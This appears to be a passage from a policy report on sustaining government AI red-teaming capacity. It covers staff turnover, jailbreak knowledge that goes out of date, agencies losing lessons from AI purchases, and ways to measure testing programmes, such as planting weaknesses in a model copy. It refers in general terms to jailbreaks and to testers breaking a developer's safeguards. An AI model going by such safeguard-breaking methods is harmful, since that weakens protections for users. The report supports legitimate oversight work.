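Losing staff to developers is the most obvious threat to a testing office. Suppose an office has 20 testers and a quarter of its staff leave each year. After three years, about eight of the original testers will remain. If each replacement takes six months to become useful, the office also loses two and a half person-years of work each year, or an eighth of its capacity.

That rate of turnover would be difficult but manageable if people don't all leave at once and the office keeps good records. Software also helps. Tests written in a program such as UK AISI's Inspect remain after a tester leaves, and her successor can see how she graded an answer, but the office does lose her sense of when a model is about to stop refusing.

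The public may still benefit when a tester joins a developer, because she'll probably improve its safeguards. People also move the other way, as Christiano did. The bigger worry is that a tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be gentle with its model this year, so a cooling-off period makes sense for public testers as well as private auditors. But a long one would make recruiting harder.

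### Knowledge that goes out of date

Some of what testers learn is useful for only a few months. If half of all known jailbreaks stopped working with each new model, only about 3% would still work after five models. A tester who took a year off would have to relearn many of the tricks.

Other knowledge lasts much longer. The steps that make a pathogen hard to grow don't change when a developer releases a new model, and neither does the need to check whether a test's software has crashed. The software that the NSA attacked in 1997 is long gone, but Martelle calls the difficulty of dividing responsibility between the military and the police "now-familiar". Regular testing is therefore more useful than occasional testing for knowledge that dates quickly, because it needs constant practice. For knowledge that lasts, it matters more that people write down what they learned.

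### Lessons that stay in one office

Agencies often don't write down what they learn. GAO looked in detail at 13 AI purchases, covering 44 contracts and agreements, at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the VA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. None of the four was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. Officials said their departments' policies didn't require it. The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned through a GSA website, but they had little ready to put there.

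Two of GAO's examples show how this wastes knowledge:

- The VA abandoned an AI system meant to spot signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers, because it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify its cost. Staff didn't record what they had learned, although the VA has several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide.
- The disaster agency FEMA used an AI system to assess damage from aerial images. Staff found that it had trouble telling different types of homes apart, and told the supplier, but left no record for colleagues who might use the same contract in another disaster. FEMA has since retired the system.

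These lessons come from buying AI rather than red-teaming it, and GAO says its 13 cases don't represent all federal purchases. Still, the FEMA finding was in effect a test result. If an agency loses track of a system's weaknesses even when lives depend on that system, there's no reason to assume it will keep better records of red-teaming.

GAO also found agencies that had learned. The staff of Maven, a military programme that looks for possible targets in images, realised that their early contracts were too vague to hold suppliers to account, and wrote stricter requirements into later ones. GSA runs its own tests on the leading models it offers to agencies, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Such testing makes officials better at judging a developer's claims, and it requires no secret knowledge.

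All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require staff to collect and share lessons. The Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guide by the end of July 2026. The equivalent for red-teaming would be a two-page note, written after each test, on what failed, what surprised the testers and what they would do differently. The TRAINS Taskforce could send each note to every member agency.

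Secrecy is harder to overcome than forgetfulness. Sare and Abernethy spent years trying to get the records of Eligible Receiver released so that others could learn from it. Abernethy complained that "politics and agendas" had blocked most of their efforts. Martelle published the new records 21 years after the exercise ended, and parts of them were still blacked out. The same could easily happen with classified AI tests, with one group of officials learning a great deal and the next agency starting from nothing.

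Agencies also need staff to apply the lessons of an exercise. According to the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021), a report on Eligible Receiver raised this problem, showing that the Defense Department's technical staff was shrinking while its task grew. CISA is in a similar position now, after its staff cuts.

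### How to measure it

The number of tests a programme has run, though the easiest measure of it, doesn't show whether anyone has learned anything. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations could come from a team that improved each time or one that repeated the same routine.

Testing what the staff can do unaided would be more useful. For example, a year after the Scale benchmark came out, CAISI's own staff could try to write 50 new chemistry questions, run them on a new model and explain any strange results without calling the company. A developer could also plant ten weaknesses in a copy of a model and see how many the staff find. If they find five alone and eight with a contractor's help, the contractor probably still has some skill that the staff lack, though with only ten weaknesses the difference could be luck.

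Forecasts would be an easy way to check first-hand knowledge. Before each test, the testers and the officials they advise could write down the score they expect. If their guesses get closer to the actual scores over several models, they are learning how models behave. If only the testers' guesses improve, the knowledge isn't reaching the officials.

To measure its response to incidents, the government could time its drills. In the first drill, officials might take two hours to reach someone with the authority to act, and in the third they might take 20 minutes. Solar Sunrise suggests that they should also check whether anyone has fixed the problems found in the previous drill.

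Retention is easy to count, but the figures can mislead. If the three CAISI officials move to the White House, CAISI's retention will fall even though the government will have lost nobody. It makes more sense to count how many of the people who ran last year's tests still work anywhere in government, and to check whether the office can still run those tests without the ones who left.

Whether a test result changed anyone's decision is the most important thing to measure and the hardest. CAISI and UK AISI have had some success in changing developers' decisions, since Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards after government researchers broke them. CAISI's minor part in the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models suggests that test results have had less influence on decisions inside the American government.

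Officials could make a test's effect on their decisions easier to judge by recording what they intend to do before they see the result. If they planned to allow a release and then asked for a repair, the test made a difference. But if a programme gets credit only for changing decisions, its staff will have a reason to make every finding sound alarming. It should also get credit for a good test that confirms a model is safe enough to release, provided officials would have acted on the opposite result.
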